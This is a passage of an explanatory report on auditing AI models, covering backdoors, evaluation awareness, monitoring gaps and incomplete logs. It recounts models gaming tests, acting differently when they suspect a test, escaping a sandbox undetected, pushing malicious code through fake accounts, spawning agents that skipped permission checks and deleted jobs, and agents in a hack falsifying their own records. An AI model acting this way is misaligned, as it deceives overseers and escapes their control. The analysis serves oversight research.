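The tools often revealed relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about code. Trying to make the models more honest made the audits worse, because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent spent its time on those. Internal evidence clearly helped in one case. With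 ordinary chat, the agent noticed a hidden bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16. It did so in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

These figures depend on both the tool and the agent using it, so a better investigator might get more out of the same features. Three of the five white-box tools read the model's activity only on 50 generic prompts, and none of the 13 set-ups let the agent train the model. The best black-box tools require the auditor to control the raw text the model receives, which a chat window doesn't allow.

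Natural language autoencoders have since done better than some rival tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an auditing game in which agents tried to find the hidden motivation of a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Agents that had the autoencoder but not the training data succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, though that was four to five times as often as agents without the autoencoder.

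Even the best of these results gives an auditor only weak grounds for declaring a model free of flaws. If an audit catches 58% of flawed models, finding nothing lowers the odds of a flaw by at most a factor of 2.4, and by less if the audit also raises false alarms.

### Irrelevant evidence that looks internal

Internal evidence can also make an audit report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026), the auditor was a small language model. Its task was to write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies and cite evidence for its findings, not to look for flaws in a model. In one version, the evidence was surface notes on the passage, such as key sentences. In another, it came from inside a second small model that had processed the passage, and included labelled features and guesses at what that model was about to write.

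The auditor made 10.13 citations per report with internal evidence, against 3.87 with surface evidence. Part of the difference arose because the internal package held about 20 items and the surface package about three. Yoo then added a control that used internal evidence from a different passage, without telling the auditor. The auditor still made 9.65 citations per report. It cited 96% of the sparse autoencoder labels when they came from the wrong passage and 93% when they came from the right one.

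Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Reports written with genuine internal evidence were about as correct as those written with surface evidence (4.60 against 4.68), but they tied their claims to the text of the passage less well (3.25 against 4.52). With the shuffled evidence, 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence they cited, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions made sense would have accepted these 39 reports. The auditor wrote the best reports on average when it had both surface and internal evidence, though it still misused some of the internal evidence.

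Yoo did not test human auditors, who might have noticed the mismatch. But anyone who commissions an audit that relies on internal evidence can repeat the check by giving the auditor evidence from the wrong case. If the auditor is just as confident, the conclusion did not depend on the evidence.

Written descriptions of internal activity carry a similar risk, because they can be fluent without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether a monitor could tell true descriptions from false ones. The monitor picked the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activity. It did so in only 56% to 64% of comparisons when the alternative was a fluent version of the true description with false claims inserted, and guessing would give 50%. Training rewards descriptions for identifying the right activity, which they can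 do while getting some details wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions that reduce the number of false claims, but they also found that training an autoencoder for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Some flaws would escape any practical inspection of the weights. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows its key change a model's answer by slightly altering the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

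Their first result applies to any such model and covers auditors with black-box access. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the altered model and the original differ, even if they can query both.

The second result covers auditors who also have the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can tell the altered model from one trained honestly. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The result also concerns deliberate sabotage, so it gives no reason to think that accidental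 training flaws are equally hard to find.

Auditors who have the weights can do more against backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the condition that triggers such a backdoor. A training procedure that teaches a model to recognise the condition is also a method for learning it, and the defender can run the same procedure. But the defender must first obtain inputs that trigger the backdoor. The proof does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the randomness of training.

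Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead of the finished model. A trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure, using random numbers that it did not choose. Training with such a proof would cost considerably more than ordinary training. The approach is better suited to a company that only supplies computing power than to one that also designs the training.

### Which claims suffer most

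Lack of inside access most weakens the claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability. In the Institute's game, weeks of reading and prompting failed to reveal an ability that training on one example then brought out. An auditor who cannot train the model, even through an API, can report how it responded to the prompts tried but has much weaker grounds for saying what it can do. Claims about why a model behaves as it does are also weaker. Casper and colleagues find that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

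Nobody can make a strong case that a model has no hidden aims or behaviours, even with access to its weights. Internal tools can add to the evidence, and auditors who have access should use them, but they strengthen the case only modestly, so auditors without them lose only a modest amount of support for this claim.

Claims that a flaw exists lose almost nothing, because anyone with an API key can repeat the prompt that exposed it.

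Black-box access can also be enough when a model is small and has few inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that use 25 facts about a stroke patient to predict how the patient will fare. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by querying it and found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A purpose-written script found all 24. Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two networks without planted flaws, but this barely improved how accurately it described them. The task was much easier than auditing a language model, since an auditor can vary 25 inputs systematically and the instructions named the kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in nearly every model without a planted flaw, but further queries could show which of these problems were real.

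Sometimes auditors would learn more from evidence outside the model, such as its training data, than from seeing inside it. Lamerton and Roger trained models to serve one politician's interests in narrow circumstances. Black-box auditors found nothing until they knew which politician to ask about, but an AI monitor reading samples of the training data flagged some of the examples that caused this behavior.

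## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

An auditor who cannot see a model's training data or internals has to judge it by its behavior in tests. Those tests are evidence about real use only if the model would behave the same way there. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, puts this in doubt. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass every test and still behave badly in real use.

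More tests of the same kind don't help if the model can tell them apart from real work. If it passes 3,000 such tests, the limit of about 1 failure in 1,000 applies only to tasks that look like tests. The trigger in Srivastava's theorem would be any sign that the work is real. Nearly every real input contains such a sign and few test inputs do. Until the tests become more realistic, the worst-case error of an evaluator who draws them at random therefore stays near a quarter of L, the extra harm the unsafe model does.

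Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

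### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it can mention a test without behaving any differently. Published figures differ in whether they measure recognition, mention or changed behaviour.

The highest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developer intends, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested. It also doesn't show that the model could tell tests from real work, because it might consider the possibility just as often during real work.

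Some models' reasoning includes this suspicion even in conversations with real users. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The reasoning included a suspicion that the prompt was an evaluation in 9.5% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, and in 14% and 7.5% of cases on two sets of harmful requests written as tests. Some WildChat users may have been running tests of their own, but an auditor still needs a rate from ordinary use to compare with the rate from tests.

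*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness affects what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal activity connects the awareness to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, and three earlier Claude models in 32% to 36%. This measure is closer to what an auditor needs than the 96% figure. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader cannot tell how far to correct the results.

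Counting how often models mention being tested can also give the wrong trend. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model brought up testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths. However, asking afterwards may prompt a thought that the model did not have while it was working.

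Reading the model's internal activity might avoid both problems, but the available tools are not yet good enough. Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open-weight models. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a test prompt as more test-like than a real chat more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. Heidari and colleagues conclude that what a model represents internally can differ from what it writes. Another possibility is that the probes partly detect something else, such as differences in style between exam questions and casual chat. For four of the six models, a random direction in the internal activity correlated with the model's statements at least as well as the probe did.

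Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. This gave them a label to check the tools against. They tested whether three kinds of internal tool could predict the sign before it appeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best version of each tool scored between 0.63 and 0.72 on the median test set. These scores overstate the tools' performance, since each was the best of several variants. The experiment used only one model, and the sign is a stand-in for awareness, but the results give auditors with white-box access little reason to think they can reliably detect unspoken awareness.

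### Does awareness change behaviour?

To test whether a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, researchers can steer it, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity while the model runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The model may have been behaving well because it knew about the test, but the steering might also have weakened its good behaviour directly.

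Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They collected reasoning from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, and had another model mark the sentences that mentioned a test. They then found the neurons whose activity differed most between those sentences and the rest of the reasoning. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at the level usual for the unmarked sentences and gave the model new prompts. They repeated the procedure on versions of another open model, OLMo 3.

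Changing selected neurons cut the share of responses in which the models mentioned tests from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and the test set, to at most 1.4%. Changing the same number of random neurons had little effect. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the selected neurons were changed, but this does not prove that it had been refusing because it suspected a test.

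The text about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, which also occurred in responses that did not mention a test. Feng and colleagues found that the same neurons also pushed the model directly towards refusing. When they preserved that push and changed everything else as before, the model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals came back. This suggests that about half of the apparent effect of awareness came from damage to the model's ordinary tendency to refuse. The rest may come from unspoken awareness or other side effects.

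An auditor should therefore treat increased misbehaviour under steering as a warning, but not as a measurement of how the model behaves in real use. Unchanged behaviour is mildly reassuring, provided the steering removed the model's awareness of being tested and not just its mentions of it.

Other experiments, several of which Donnelly and colleagues summarise, differ on the size of the effect. Schoen and colleagues edited models' reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being in a test, and this changed how often the models acted covertly. Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that varied between models in both size and direction. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) compares how openly 15 models' reasoning reflects a preference when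 it comes from the user and when it comes from a tool. Eleven of the models mentioned being in a test in under 5% of responses in every condition, and excluding those responses did not remove the difference between the two sources.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

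Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation where nobody could get hurt. A model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated can do real damage.

### Written reasoning as a second source of evidence

If a model might be behaving well only because it is being tested, an auditor can look for that motive in its chain of thought. METR did this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming, but called this evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be. The check also depended on OpenAI's unverified statement that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

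Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also falls on reasoning that mentions them. The model could respond by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking just as many without mentioning them. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts visible in the reasoning would see an improvement either way, but in the second case the reasoning would have become a less reliable guide to the model's conduct.

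Written reasoning can lose its value without any such penalty, because a model that can do more work without writing it down leaves less to read. AISI measures this with mathematics problems that a model must answer without showing its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when researchers instruct them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that they are being monitored.

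Monitors also have to interpret a model's written reasoning. When Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, a monitor could have read all of its reasoning and still been misled about whether it had good grounds for attacking them.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own activity records, they did so openly in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered that reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The absence of suspicious reasoning should therefore count as weaker evidence for a 2026 model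 than for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where METR already considered it weak.

### When fewer visible faults are bad news

METR found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because a company that could catch these would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI for extensively monitoring the model's use inside the company, sharing the incidents it found with METR, and not training against the chain of thought, which reduced the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. Without these practices, the visible faults would be weaker evidence that OpenAI could catch the more dangerous tendencies.

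METR also had specific reasons, based on GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior, for warning that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. In one reported incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw the model reason extensively about the test environment.

Anthropic drew a less comforting conclusion from visible misbehaviour. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two responses are compatible. A detected incident should lower confidence in the model but raise confidence in the monitoring, because it is evidence that the model misbehaves and that somebody can detect it.

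Taken alone, METR's argument could make every result count against the model, since many faults would be taken as evidence of misalignment and few faults as evidence that it is hiding something. To avoid this, an auditor has to decide in advance which results would count in the model's favor. A fall in recorded incidents is not enough, because that number depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitors notice.

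Suppose a company records 40 incidents per million jobs with one model and 10 with its successor. If its monitors catch 80% of incidents from both models, the true rate has fallen from 50 to 12.5. But if the second model is harder to monitor and the monitors catch only 20% of its incidents, the true rate is still 50.

A monitor's catch rate can change substantially between models. In one AISI experiment, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2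 with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure combines skill at getting out with skill at avoiding notice. Even so, the result shows that a company cannot assume its monitors work as well on a new model as they did on the last one.

A fall in incidents would be good news if the monitors still caught about as many staged cases of misbehaviour as before. The auditor would also want to know that the developer had not trained the model against the signals that the monitors rely on. Staged cases may be easier to catch than real ones, so missing them is stronger evidence that a monitor has stopped working than catching them is that it still works.

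It would also be good news if the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, a property Cheema calls evaluation invariance. A model that recognises every test but never changes its behaviour can safely be judged by its test results, so a high rate of test awareness is not bad in itself. The important measure is how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, which developers seldom report.

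Without that information, even specialists can disagree about an apparent improvement. Claude models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when researchers recreated the July incident. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the newer models also behaved better in runs where they showed no suspicion, that would be evidence for better training, although they could have suspected a test without saying so.

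### Recovering part of the signal

Auditors can make tests harder to recognise. A model may notice when a tool returns an implausible response or when the data in a scenario are inconsistent (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). An outside auditor with enough time can fix many such flaws using only an API key. But a realistic test still has to give the model some opportunity to misbehave, and a capable model may find that opportunity suspicious.

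Records of what models do in everyday work avoid much of this problem because nobody has staged the situation. This made the incidents from OpenAI's internal monitoring valuable to METR. A model may still detect signs of monitoring during such work, but there are fewer signs that the consequences are imaginary.

Records of tests can also help when a test unintentionally affects real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts with internet access, and a fourth case was later found among them. The company then scanned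 roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe. These searches revealed conduct that no test had been designed to measure, though the first also shows that a large search can easily miss relevant cases.

Outside auditors rarely have records on this scale. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose placing independent evaluators inside the developer. The evaluators would check whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, whether they would catch an agent acting without authorisation, and whether they can be trusted. Apollo Research, where the proposal originated, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

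## What can be concluded from incomplete or altered logs?

Even an evaluator working inside a developer may find some records missing. How much this matters depends on the size of the gaps and what caused them.

### How far the true rate can be from the logged rate

Suppose logs cover a share c of a model's activity, and the model misbehaves in a share r of what they cover. Nobody knows the rate in the unlogged part, so call it u. The true rate is

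cr + (1 − c)u.

If the logs cover a fraction c of jobs and show incidents in a fraction r of those, the true rate lies between cr and cr + (1 − c), because the rate u in the unlogged jobs could be anything from 0 to 1. For example, if the logs cover 90% of jobs and contain no incidents, the model may have misbehaved in anywhere from 0 to 10% of all jobs.

Reading more of the logs barely narrows this range. An auditor who checks 3,000 randomly chosen logged jobs and finds no misbehavior can conclude, by the rule of three, that r is below about 1 in 1,000. The upper limit on the true rate is then 10.09%, and checking three million jobs would only lower it to about 10%. A developer would have to log more than 99.9% of jobs to show in this way that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them.

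The search that uncovered three of Anthropic's break-ins found six affected runs among 141,006, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. That is about 1 in 23,500. If the search had covered 99% of the relevant runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, more than 200 times the observed rate, because every run it missed could have been affected. Calculating this upper limit requires knowing the coverage. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered.

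An auditor can conclude much more from an incomplete log if there is good reason to think the gaps are random, because the unlogged jobs should then resemble the logged ones. For example, a developer that logs a random tenth of its jobs is missing 90% of the record but can still estimate the rate of misbehaviour without bias.

The argument fails if misbehaviour makes a gap more likely. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 of a million jobs, and logging fails in 10% of ordinary jobs but in 90% of those with misbehaviour. The logs then contain only 100 of the 1,000 incidents, so the logged rate of misbehaviour is about a ninth of the true rate. This error can't be detected from the share of jobs logged, which is still about 90%.

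Gaps in logs can be linked to misconduct even when no model is trying to hide anything. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts a case from that report. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of servers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. These were also outside the company's monitoring, so the work with the weakest safeguards went unrecorded. Staff found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

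Even a random sample is a poor way to catch something that happens only once. Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the potentially harmful actions in its most common coding set-ups but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involves tools. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, an agent could take about 350 actions before there was a 50% chance that a monitor had read any of them. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) also quotes the company's admission that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

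### The investigation of the Hugging Face hack

METR's investigation of the hack of Hugging Face is a rare case in which outsiders measured how much of the record they had. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI three times, for six days in total. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

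On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and only three of those came from agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

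OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the first set, so the investigators had about 1,300 in total. They drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They could identify the agent but not the action for six more, usually because that part of the agent's transcript was missing. METR concluded that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

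Because the sample had only 100 messages, tracing 93 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 97% for coverage. Using a separate method, METR estimated that system resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the first result. But both figures describe only agents that used the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. METR found that some agents had communicated elsewhere, though it thinks this was a small minority of the relevant communication.

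The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some records of their own actions. An earlier search for deception had missed this, so better searching may have contributed as much to the discovery as the additional transcripts did. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and a report based on that visit could not have mentioned the falsified records.

At least 96 transcripts, just over 7%, contained false entries. The true share is probably higher, because the AI classifier that searched for false entries missed several known cases. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests.

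A cautious auditor could treat every altered transcript as missing. If logs cover 90% of activity and 7% of them are unreliable, the reliable coverage is about 84%, and the upper limit when no incidents are found rises from 10% to 16%. Discarding whole transcripts would be too strict here, because the agents altered only small parts of them and the rest is still informative. It would be more appropriate if the auditor had reason to suspect subtle changes, which METR looked for but did not find.

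The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the real time. To check the method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times one by one and tried to predict each from the others. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tend to cluster, so the check is a weak test of estimates in long stretches without any. One act of tampering seemed to have happened before the message board existed, which METR attributes to an error in its own analysis.

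Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators had AI agents read them. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could only spot-check it. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. For example, one described a malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. All this analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

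The other 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, and even the company's own researchers could no longer use it, so the investigators could not recreate the situation to see whether the model would behave the same way again.

### Which conclusions could METR still draw?

METR stated some conclusions firmly, hedged others and left some questions open.

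| Matter | METR's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Firm | The transcripts include the authors of nearly all sampled messages |
| Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task | Firm | They wrote this in their reasoning |
| Agents falsified some records of their own actions | Firm | At least 96 transcripts contain clear evidence |
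| Agents did not materially alter the messages on the board | Hedged | METR saw only failed attempts, but agents had gained administrator access by the day before OpenAI copied the board |
| Agents did not erase earlier parts of their transcripts | Hedged | METR found only failures, but a success might have removed its own traces |
| Agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans | Hedged | The AI-run searches found only weak examples but could have missed stronger ones |
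| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Left open | Outside the agreed scope |
| How did training produce this behaviour, and will OpenAI's remedies work? | Left open | Outside the agreed scope |

The firm conclusions are all claims that something happened. More complete records might raise the numbers but would be unlikely to overturn the findings. The hedged conclusions are claims that something did not happen or was rare, so they depend on what the missing records contain.

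METR also supports its hedged conclusions by arguing that agents that had learned to erase all trace of their actions would probably have left evidence of partial successes along the way, and the investigators saw only crude tests and repeated failures. This argument deserves some weight, but the gaps in the transcripts may not be random. METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that the agents' experiments with tampering had caused some of the resets that erased parts of the transcripts. If so, records are more likely to be missing from the periods when agents were tampering.

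Complete logs would not have been enough to stop the attack, because people also have to act on them. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19.

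### Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these filters as smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and harmful answers. In its August 2026 risk report, the company disclosed that the filters had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. On these platforms, outside contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

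A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged. An auditor who looked at that record during those eleven months would have seen no flags from these platforms, just as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

Anthropic still had the conversations themselves. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

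This is much better evidence than an empty list of flags, but its strength depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. The check on the red-teaming transcripts was also thin. Staff read 30 of the 378 and found nothing concerning, but at 95% confidence, up to about 34 of the others could still be concerning. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's conversations could be among the 348 that staff did not read.

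Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the company reasons that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi disagrees, arguing that someone held up by a single problem might need only one good answer, which would make the shortness of the conversations much less reassuring.

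The company became less confident in its safeguards as a whole. It now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it corrected the risk rating it had published in February, when the gap was still open. That response is sensible, because the February report had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, and if one fault went unnoticed for eleven months, others could too.

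### What makes a log trustworthy?

A log should be kept where the system it describes can't change it. Agents in the Hugging Face incident edited log files, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI had recorded those through a separate mechanism.

Separate storage doesn't protect a log from the people who run it. METR had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed no sign of redaction. A developer can make such a statement checkable by chaining the entries together with a hash function H, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same one. The fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

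h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1)).

If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the developer should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as an auditor. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the log contains. But if the auditor later receives the full log, they can recalculate the fingerprints and see whether anyone has since changed, removed or inserted an entry in the part of the log covered by the one they were sent.

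The recording system should also sign each entry with a secret key, so that an auditor can tell which system wrote it. The model must not be able to get the key, because it could then sign forged entries. Each entry also needs a time from a clock that the model can't change. With reliable times on every action, METR would not have had to reconstruct the order of events.

None of this proves that a log is complete, because a chain protects only the entries it contains. To find missing entries, an auditor can compare the log with a separate count, such as the number of responses the developer's servers generated. A developer can also send a harmless test request through every route to the model each day. Each request should trigger a flag, so if a flag is missing from the log, something is broken. Such a test on the human feedback platforms could have exposed Anthropic's gap within a day.

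An intact log can also contain false information. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts recorded what the agents' tools appeared to do, which in some places differed from what had happened. The best protection is a second record from a system the agents do not control. For example, OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack to July 13. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access that day, and METR's reading of the transcripts was consistent with that date.

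### What developers cannot log

Privacy rules can prevent a developer from keeping records. Some of Anthropic's customers have zero-retention terms, under which the company does not store their conversations. It can still run filters on each request as it arrives, but nobody can later check what the filters missed. Anthropic could review the 133 million contractor exchanges only because it had kept them. If it had deleted conversations after 30 days, records from only about 9% of the eleven months would have remained when it found the fault, and with zero retention there would have been none.

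Anthropic is moving towards 30-day retention for its most capable models. The company argues that some attacks consist of requests that look harmless individually, and that it caught several attacks through compromised customer accounts only by comparing many requests over time. Retention gives ordinary customers less privacy, and according to ai.rud.is, some highly regulated ones will probably leave. If a developer kept only a count of flags and deleted the text, nobody could check whether the filters had been right. Customers who choose zero retention are also not a random sample. Most have legitimate reasons for wanting privacy, but anyone planning misuse would prefer it too.

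When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can run the model on their own computers without the developer seeing the inputs or outputs. For that use c is 0, so the logs are consistent with any rate of misbehaviour from 0 to 100%. Companies that host the model for others can keep their own logs, but people who want to avoid being logged can run it privately. The developer can't start logging later, because it can't recall the copies. It may still hear about harm from victims, researchers or the police, but it can't calculate a rate from these reports, because nobody knows how many times people have used the model.

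## How can an auditor know which model was tested?

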